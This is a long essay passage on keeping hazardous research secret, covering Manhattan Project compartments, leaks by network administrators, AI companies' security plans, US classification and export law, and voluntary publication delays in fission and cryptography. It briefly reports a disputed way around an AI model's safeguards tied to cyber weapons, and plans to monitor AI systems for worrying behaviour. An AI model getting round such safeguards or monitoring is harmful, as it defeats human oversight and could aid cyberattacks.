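Compartments created a safety hazard at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee uranium enrichment site. The physicist Richard Feynman described the hazard in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The plant's staff knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store together. Nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw how they handled tanks of uranium solution and realised they planned to handle the enriched material the same way. A chain reaction in a tank could have killed workers with radiation and shut the plant, though it would not have destroyed the town.

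Colleagues at Los Alamos calculated which arrangements were safe, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain them. The officer in charge hesitated to let him tell the engineers the reason for the safety rules. Feynman argued that people could not follow such rules reliably without understanding them. On Oppenheimer's advice, he added that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant unless the engineers were told. The officer agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

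Feynman also described a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, partly because they began to invent better methods. Feynman was recalling this 30 years later and may have exaggerated, and the group would have improved with practice anyway. Still, it is plausible that people solve a problem faster when they know what it is.

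Leo Szilard, a physicist who disliked Groves intensely, claimed that compartments had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. Espionage is supposed to have saved the Soviet Union roughly the same amount of time. Szilard's figure is one angry participant's guess, and scientists' complaints describe only part of the project. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components. Most of his workforce built and ran factories, and workers such as pipefitters could do their jobs well without attending scientific discussions.

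Groves's defenders can also reply that compartments hid the project's purpose from tens of thousands of people who did not need to know it, and that the danger at Oak Ridge came from misapplying his rule. The engineers needed to know only how uranium behaves in water, and Feynman could explain that without telling them how a bomb works.

Need-to-know decisions are harder than they look because whoever makes them has to understand both the secret and the other person's job. The physicists who knew about the danger did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the engineers could not ask for a fact they did not know existed. Segrè discovered the problem only because he was allowed to visit.

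### Administrators and shared networks

Groves kept his secrets mainly on paper, behind fences, but the people who maintain a computer network can often read far more than their work requires.

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard when the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He helped maintain computer networks for an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance because of the material on those networks. He had no need to know about the war in Ukraine, but his account let him search a shared intelligence network. He posted what he found to friends on Discord, a chat service, and it spread from there across the internet.

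The Air Force's inspector general found that his colleagues had several times caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, and that some of them deliberately did not report everything they knew. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. Need-to-know was the official rule throughout, but the network did not enforce it and his unit enforced it only half-heartedly.

The wide access was deliberate. After the attacks of September 2001, investigators criticised American agencies for withholding information from one another, and the agencies began to share more. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, was also a system administrator when he began copying NSA files. Afterwards the NSA's director said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90%. Such administrators belong in N in the earlier formula, even if no compartment's list includes them.

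### AI companies and their own secrets

So far, AI companies have mostly compartmentalized commercial secrets, such as methods of training models. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting". *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) links the change to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a competing model that January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that only colleagues with access to the o1 project, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it during development. OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not responding to a specific incident. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, which is similar to Condon's complaint.

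Published security commitments put more emphasis on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, than on research results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists approval by several people and detailed logging for access to weights, along with staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. The list, which is explicitly incomplete, does not mention compartments for research results.

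In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for several clearance levels and for compartments covering, among other things, its training techniques. In May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state, which would have included Fuchs, from the threats its security standard had to withstand. At the time Anthropic reported that employees who wanted access to weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that their permission expired automatically. It was also limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. This works well for weights because the files are enormous, but it would do less to protect a hazardous finding, which might fit on one page.

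Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then and now plans to monitor its own staff more closely. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees but withholds parts from the public to avoid helping attackers. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic doubted in May that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Google DeepMind also raised its standard in April 2026, adding measures against insiders, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

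The most detailed plan for compartments in AI research comes from RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with 20 experts about protecting the techniques behind AI progress. As with many hazardous findings, someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation. The report sets out five security levels and illustrates them with a researcher who needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. At the lowest level, any employee can open the recipe. The other four levels work as follows.

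| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A member of the other compartment writes a summary without the recipe, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her; each compartment has its own encryption keys |
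| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The teams work in separate secure buildings, and staff carry the summary between them under a two-person rule |

Level 5 also bans remote work, limits travel and may include living quarters on site. This would closely resemble wartime Los Alamos, but without the colloquium where scientists discussed work from across the laboratory.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. The experts agreed that compartments were essential and that people were the main risk, but they disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the lost productivity. An internal AI tool, such as a coding assistant, can have the same kind of excessive access that Teixeira had, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a tool could reveal compartmented material to staff who are not on the list.

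### Which threats compartments reduce

Compartments are most useful against careless talk and broad theft. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. An intruder in such a system can read any staff posts that the compromised account can see. If staff discuss a hazardous finding only in its own compartment, on a separate network, the same break-in does not reach it.

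A trusted insider can still leak everything in their own compartment, and how much that reveals depends on the finding. Building an atomic bomb required enrichment, metallurgy and explosives, so Groves could divide the work among people who each knew a part. A weakness in a cipher may be a single idea that can't be divided this way, so anyone able to check it could leak all of it. Access logs and hidden marks in documents may help identify the leaker, which could deter some people, but they can't make the finding secret again.

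Compartments don't slow outsiders who are looking for the same flaw, and they may slow the people trying to fix it. Suppose 50 people can repair a flaw in eight weeks, and restricting the work to 10 people makes it take ten weeks. With the earlier leak rate of 0.01 and a rediscovery rate of 0.06 a year, the restriction increases the chance that the flaw stays secret until it is repaired, from 0.92 to 0.97. If the rediscovery rate is 6 a year, the same restriction lowers that chance from 0.37 to 0.31, because outsiders have two more weeks to find the flaw.

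## Classification by governments

An AI company can dismiss an employee who leaks from a compartment, but classification gives a government the legal basis to imprison the leaker. In the United States, the ordinary classification system covers only the government's own information. Separate laws cover some private research, but Congress wrote none of them with AI-run research in mind.

### How American officials classify information

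President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current US rules. Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect that disclosing it could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. They must be able to identify or describe the damage. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they should leave it unclassified.

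Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can make an original decision to classify information. Many more people classify derivatively, which means copying or summarising classified material in a new document and carrying over its markings. Information can be classified only if it falls into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction and infrastructure vulnerabilities. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or classify basic research that has no clear link to national security.

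Each classification decision must set a date or an event that will end the secrecy. An event suits findings about flaws that defenders can fix, because an official could end the secrecy when the fix is complete. If no earlier date is obvious, the default is 10 years, and the official can extend it to 25. Records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency exempts them. Agencies can exempt information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction or would weaken American cryptologic systems, so the most hazardous findings could stay secret much longer.

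A leak does not end classification. Officials may have to keep treating a document as secret after it has appeared in a newspaper.

### When the finding belongs to a private laboratory

The order covers information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A result that a private laboratory reaches with its own money is therefore not automatically included. A laboratory working under a government contract or grant, by contrast, must protect any result that it believes needs classification and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

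Telling the government about a finding probably does little to restrict the laboratory's own copy. Officials who received the AI companies' cryptographic findings could classify their own analysis of them, but the order gives them no obvious power over notes in a company's files. They could obtain that power by agreement, for example by having the laboratory's staff sign contracts like the one a former CIA officer had signed, which required him to submit his writing for review. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that he had to honour it.

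Three laws reach private work without such an agreement.

| Law | Private work it covers | When the restriction starts | Main gap for AI-generated findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and the production and use of their materials | When someone creates the information | Does not cover biology or cryptography |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | When the patent office issues an order | Does not apply if nobody seeks a patent |
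| Export controls | Controlled technology and software | When someone sends it abroad or releases it to a foreign national | Generally does not cover published research |

### Secret from birth

Before the United States joined the Second World War, some physicists had voluntarily kept results out of print. In 1946, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent law in the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category called Restricted Data. The category now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, and the use of these materials to produce energy. Lawyers describe such information as "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to classify it, and stays so unless the government releases it.

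The Act applies to universities and companies as well as government laboratories. On a literal reading, it would apply to a new bomb design that an AI model wrote at a private company, even before any employee had read it.

The US government has rarely used this power over private work. SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, is the only privately developed technology it is known to have formally classified this way. The Australian company Silex Systems developed the method and made a deal with an American enrichment firm in 1996. Australia and the United States signed a treaty on sharing the technology in 1999. In June 2001, after roughly a decade of private work, the US Department of Energy announced that parts of the process were Restricted Data. Silex Systems wanted an American partner, so it had good reason to cooperate. A developer with no American business and no treaty behind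 it would have been much harder to control.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the patent office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who deliberately violates an order can go to prison for up to two years.

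The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent total of 6,543. New orders rose from 45 in 2020 to 356 in 2024, of which the Navy and Air Force requested 281. Many orders are fairly mild. The largest group in 2024, 145 orders, was the type used for export-controlled technology, while 94 were the type used for classified inventions.

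Few of these orders apply to private inventors with no government connection. The patent office issued 43 such orders in 2018, none in 2024 and, according to the same video, 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls them constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech before publication.

The Invention Secrecy Act would cover few hazardous findings from AI laboratories. A company that fears misuse has no reason to file a patent application describing the method. A weakness in a cipher may also be a purely mathematical result, which generally cannot be patented under American law.

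### Export controls and the withdrawal of two AI models

Export controls cover information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If the rules require a licence, an American researcher without one could break the law by explaining a result to a foreign colleague in the same office.

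Under a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, research results are exempt from export controls if their authors intend to publish them. Once a company decides to keep a result restricted, the result can come under the controls if its subject does. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous finding may therefore need a licence to discuss it with a foreign expert, even though it might not need one if it published the finding. The regulation partly solves this problem by still counting research as intended for publication if the laboratory voluntarily submits it to government review and follows the outcome.

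On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls against AI models for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

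The dispute concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The evidence remained private, so outsiders could not judge which account was right.

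The legal basis was also doubtful. Anthropic's customers send questions to its computers and receive answers, but never the model itself. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to describe as releasing the model's technology, since the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls. The department could reply that users can train a copy of the model on large numbers of its answers. But its rules do not count the release of a finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export, even though an expert might, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

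Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models and identified no such answers. Rozenshtein's theory is much stronger for a hazardous finding, because a written method of attack already exists and a company that emails it to a foreign researcher has clearly handed over information. The remaining question would be whether the controls cover that subject.

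The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. The government could remove a product from the world market in an evening and use the interruption to negotiate, but it had no such power over foreign developers. An article in Lawfare noted that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run.

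The order could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein points out that even a narrower control, limited to the model's weights, could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### How well nuclear secrecy worked

The United States has classified nuclear information for longer than any other kind of hazardous research. Its officials knew from the start that they could not keep all of it secret.

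On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released a history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth and Richard Tolman, General Groves's scientific adviser, had agreed on rules for its contents. Each fact had to be safe to release, and it had to either help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. They considered a fact safe if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it once they knew that the bomb worked, if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if a group of 15 scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

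The last of these rules is a test of rediscovery. Smyth and Tolman were willing to release a fact if a group of that size would probably rediscover it at a yearly rate, r, of about one or higher. The report explained the physics of fission and described in general terms the main ways of producing bomb material, but it omitted implosion and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. It also set a simple rule for the project's scientists, who could discuss anything in the report and nothing else.

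Soviet publishers printed tens of thousands of copies of a Russian translation of the Smyth Report. One deletion may have helped Soviet scientists more than the text around it. The first American version mentioned an unexpected effect that could stop a reactor from running, and a later edition dropped the sentence. Soviet translators compared the versions, noticed the omission, and inferred that the Americans considered the effect important.

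American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime science, estimated in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves spoke of as many as 20. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test and with help from wartime espionage. Holloway judged that without espionage they would have needed until 1951 or 1952. Even then, secrecy would not account for the whole six or seven years, because much of that time went into finding uranium and building factories in a country that the war had devastated.

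By the 1960s, people who had never seen a secret document could design a nuclear bomb. The government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested this in the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience took part, although one left early. They worked only from open sources. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test, and experienced staff told them what the result would have been. After about three person-years of work, they had a plutonium implosion design that the laboratory judged would probably have worked.

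Secrecy had not stopped the physicists from designing a bomb, but the experiment made their task easier than a real country's would be. They did not have to produce plutonium or build the bomb. They received reliable answers about tests that a new weapons programme would have had to run itself, perhaps unsuccessfully. They also knew that the bomb was possible, which the scientists of 1942 did not.

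A similar thing happened with the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, worked out the bomb's basic principle from public documents and interviews and wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily banned publication. On 16 September a newspaper, the *Press Connection* of Madison, published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine printed Morland's article in November.

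The ban kept the magazine from publishing the article for six months but did not stop other people from putting the same clues together. The lawsuit probably encouraged them, because it showed that Morland was close to the truth. Similarly, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that publicly trying a leaker can confirm the leaked secret or reveal others, so agencies often punish leakers quietly or drop the matter.

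Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If secrecy about bomb design was so weak, something else must explain much of that record. The usual explanation is that the materials are hard to get. Enriching uranium or making plutonium requires large, expensive plants that other countries can often detect, and governments guard the finished material closely. The Manhattan Project's budget supports this explanation. More than 80% went to the sites that made uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs.

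But secrecy also helps to control materials, because the methods of producing them are secret too. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment centrifuges from a plant in the Netherlands. The designs helped Pakistan build its bomb, and Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. If the designs had stayed secret, those countries would probably have needed more time. Treaties and alliances also persuaded some capable countries, such as West Germany and Japan, not to build weapons.

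On balance, control of materials did more than secrecy about weapon design, though secrecy about enrichment was still useful. Many other hazardous findings have no equivalent of plutonium to control. Someone who learns how to break a cipher, for example, may need only a computer. Mark and Scher make a similar point about AI development, where the physical barriers are much lower than for nuclear weapons. Without control of materials, secrecy would have to work much better than it did for bomb designs.

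### The First Amendment problem

Many proposals for classifying AI research would extend the atomic model to private laboratories. The constitutional argument against them, which Mark and Scher set out in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects the publication of research.
2. A government order not to publish research is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has spoken.
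3. Courts allow such a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.
4. The government cannot show this for most AI research.
5. Most orders classifying private AI research would therefore be unconstitutional.

The claim that the First Amendment protects research is strongest for academic work. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech, and an appeals court largely sided with him. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the rulings do not bind courts nationwide. The digital rights group EFF, which supported the challenge, now makes the same objection to export controls on AI models.

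Mark and Scher expect less First Amendment protection for commercial research and probably none for model weights, which are machine instructions that people do not read or discuss. A hazardous finding is much more like a research paper than a set of weights. Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect text that a person produces with a language model, although the model itself has no rights. A company that wanted to publish its AI system's proof could therefore claim this protection.

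The demanding standard for prior restraints comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. National security alone was not a good enough reason to block publication. The documents were already classified when the newspapers obtained them, so classification did not settle whether anyone could publish them.

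The government could show sufficient damage more easily for some findings than for others. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas the government could point to Hiroshima when it defended atomic secrecy. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for a law covering AI research in general, most of which harms no one, but less so for an order covering a working attack on a cipher that banks use, because experts could test the attack and estimate the damage. Even then, a judge might ask whether the harm was immediate enough, and whether it was irreparable if engineers were already replacing the cipher.

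Supporters of classification reply that the Atomic Energy Act already lets the government classify private and academic research. The Act's Restricted Data category has covered such research for 80 years, and no court has struck it down. In the *Progressive* case, the only one to test the issue directly, the judge ruled for the government because a nuclear war could end everyone's right to speak. Supporters argue that Congress could define a few kinds of equally dangerous findings, and that the courts would uphold the law for the same reason.

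The precedent has limited weight because one district judge made the decision and the government dropped the case before a higher court could review it. The law may have survived for so long mainly because the government hardly ever enforces it against private speakers. The ruling also depended on the exceptional danger of hydrogen bombs, and few other findings are as dangerous. Still, the First Amendment does not rule out every restriction on research. A temporary order covering one proven method of attack, reviewed by a judge and with an expiry date linked to the repair, would have a much better chance of surviving in court than a law making a whole field secret.

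Such an order would also need a legal basis. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law gives an agency the power to classify AI research, so Congress would have to pass one. Writing the detailed rules could then take most of a year, because a proposed rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in review. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and emergency or military rules can sometimes skip the comment period. Without an exemption, developers could fix most software flaws before the government had finished deciding what to classify.

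### What classification costs

Officials have stronger reasons to classify too much than too little, because releasing a dangerous secret may end an official's career, while classifying a harmless memo rarely has consequences for them. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior security official at the Pentagon, told Congress that perhaps half of all classification decisions were excessive. Nobody has an accurate count, because outsiders cannot inspect the documents.

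Over-classification has persisted despite several reforms, including the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes an October 2026 memo in which the Pentagon's second-highest official complained that incorrect classification slows innovation and ordered a trial of AI tools to help officials classify and declassify documents. An earlier Air Force notice about these tools attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to outdated methods, and reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. One person reviewing a page every minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 1,100 years to clear it.

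The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argues that excessive secrecy and slow declassification prevent the public and lawmakers from judging whether government actions are lawful or effective. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, estimated that it cost the government about $18.4 billion in 2017.

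Mistakes can also survive longer when few experts can look for them. In 1993 the American government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The NSA classified the chip's cipher, Skipjack. Five outside cryptographers with access to it reported no weakness. A year later Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher testing a sample device, discovered that users could defeat the wiretapping feature. The flaw was in another part of the system, which the five reviewers' report had not covered. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, other cryptographers quickly found an attack on a version only slightly weaker than the real one. The attack did not break the full cipher, but it showed people outside the NSA how small the safety margin was.

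The American government is now applying similar secrecy to its tests of AI models. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. Publishing the tests could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that independent researchers cannot check where officials have set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Some of the people who build the models may not learn the results either, because they lack a security clearance.

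## Delaying or redacting publication

Most scientists never handle classified material, and the First Amendment makes it hard for the American government to stop them from publishing. Scientists, journals and funders therefore mostly decide what outsiders learn about the research and when. They have four options for handling a hazardous finding.

| Option | What outsiders learn at first | Who can impose it |
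|---|---|---|
| Delay everything | Nothing | Author, journal or funder; a state if a law or contract allows it |
| Publish the conclusion without the method | That it can be done | Author and journal together, sometimes at the request of a funder or state |
| Release in stages | A weaker or partial version | Whoever holds the result |
| Warn before anyone has done the dangerous work | That a line of research could end badly | Anyone can give the warning; a funder can refuse money and a state can pass a ban |

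Authors have the most control, because they can withhold a result without asking anybody. A journal can refuse a paper, but the author may then send it to another journal or post it online. Funders can set conditions before the work starts, but these bind only the researchers they fund.

### Fission research, 1939–1942

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom and releases more neutrons, which break up more atoms. Two years later he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and secrecy foreign to science. Szilard had expected this response, writing that action would seem premature to many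 people "until it will be too late to take any action".

The discovery of uranium fission in Germany in December 1938 made the danger much more concrete. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Only two groups were doing the relevant experiment, one at Columbia University in New York under Enrico Fermi and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939 that they might need to keep such results out of print, and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

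The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On 31 March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris and proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

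Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. They might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, if a rival published first. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. A news service had also wrongly reported that another American team had published the main result, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

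The Americans then released their papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official nuclear research.

The second attempt went better, partly because Europe was at war. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactor design in February 1940. That spring, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Carbon could therefore serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they cause fission more readily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the number, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it secret.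 German physicists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Seeing the American figure could have led them to correct the mistake. Keeping it secret did almost no harm, though it may not have changed the outcome, because Germany's programme had other problems.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He delayed publication at Szilard's request, but on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report by the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the first step along this route. They had not seen the connection with fission, and even responsible authors cannot hold back a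 result whose danger they do not recognise.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, solved much of this problem by setting up a committee to review papers on fission before journals published them. (Weart dates his proposal to about the beginning of June 1940, while Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* puts it in April.) Editors agreed to send Breit any paper on the subject. His committee mailed it to a few experts, released it if they thought it harmless, and otherwise withheld it. Breit promised that authors would eventually see their work in print with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium early in 1941, its papers were also withheld, and the *Physical Review* published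 them, along with Turner's, in 1946.

However, readers could see that papers were missing. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one because there was too little new research that was not secret. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. He was surprised that nobody abroad responded. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh and found that the fission papers had stopped and the best-known researchers in the field were publishing nothing at all. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet programme.

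His inference was correct, though it probably mattered less than the popular story suggests. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since 1941, so Stalin's government had better evidence than missing journal articles. Withholding findings can still reveal that something is being hidden. In 2026, an embargo of only two weeks on a cryptographic finding set off rumours. Breit's committee could have made the missing papers less obvious by encouraging well-known physicists to keep publishing on other subjects, but most of them were too busy working on the bomb.

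### The unilateralist's curse

In the spring of 1939, several laboratories had agreed to delay publication, but one refused, and that was enough to end the attempt. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose that several well-meaning groups have the same finding, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that any one of them can publish it alone. Each group estimates the harm and benefit with some error. The group that most underestimates the harm is the most likely to publish, so the outcome depends on the worst estimate instead of the average one.

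If each of n groups has a chance p of wrongly deciding to publish, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten groups independently decide whether to publish a hazardous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it, the probability that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With three groups it is 27%, and with 30 groups it is 96%.

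Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group. The groups might discuss the finding and vote, or each might ask why nobody else has published. If the ten groups publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65% to about 0.015%, provided they make errors independently. If all ten rely on the same expert, they will all be wrong whenever the expert is, and the chance of a wrong decision is 10% with or without a vote.

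A veto creates the opposite problem. If publication would be beneficial, but any of the ten groups can block it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 65% chance that the public never sees the result. Scientists who want more caution tend to cite the first calculation, but the second applies equally well to a journal that needs approval from many reviewers.

The calculation also assumes that the groups agree on what counts as harm and differ only in their estimates. Joliot, however, disagreed with Szilard partly because he valued openness for its own sake. A group also cannot defer to others unless it knows they exist, and two laboratories keeping the same secret from each other do not know about each other.

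### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

American cryptographers tried a system much like Breit's in peacetime. After academics published public-key encryption in the 1970s, the NSA feared that open research would help foreign governments protect their messages or read American ones. Its director, Bobby Inman, asked universities to discuss the problem, and the American Council on Education, which represents them, set up a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, which authors were free to ignore.

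George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was the only member of the group to dissent. In 1978 the government had placed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device, then withdrawn it after protests. Davida argued that restrictions would damage American research and that the NSA had not shown they were needed.

Some authors used the system, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. The review probably kept little secret, since authors abroad were under no pressure to take part and the American authors most determined to publish could skip it. Breit's physicists had shared a fear of Germany, whereas many cryptographers thought wider use of strong encryption was good.

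A dispute in 1989 showed how little control remained once a paper had circulated. Ralph Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper describing new ciphers designed to run quickly in software. Xerox sought official approval, the NSA asked it not to publish, and both Xerox and Merkle accepted the delay. Somebody who had received the paper for review then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

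### Bird flu and the missing channel

The best-known attempt to publish a conclusion without its method concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin separately produced modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

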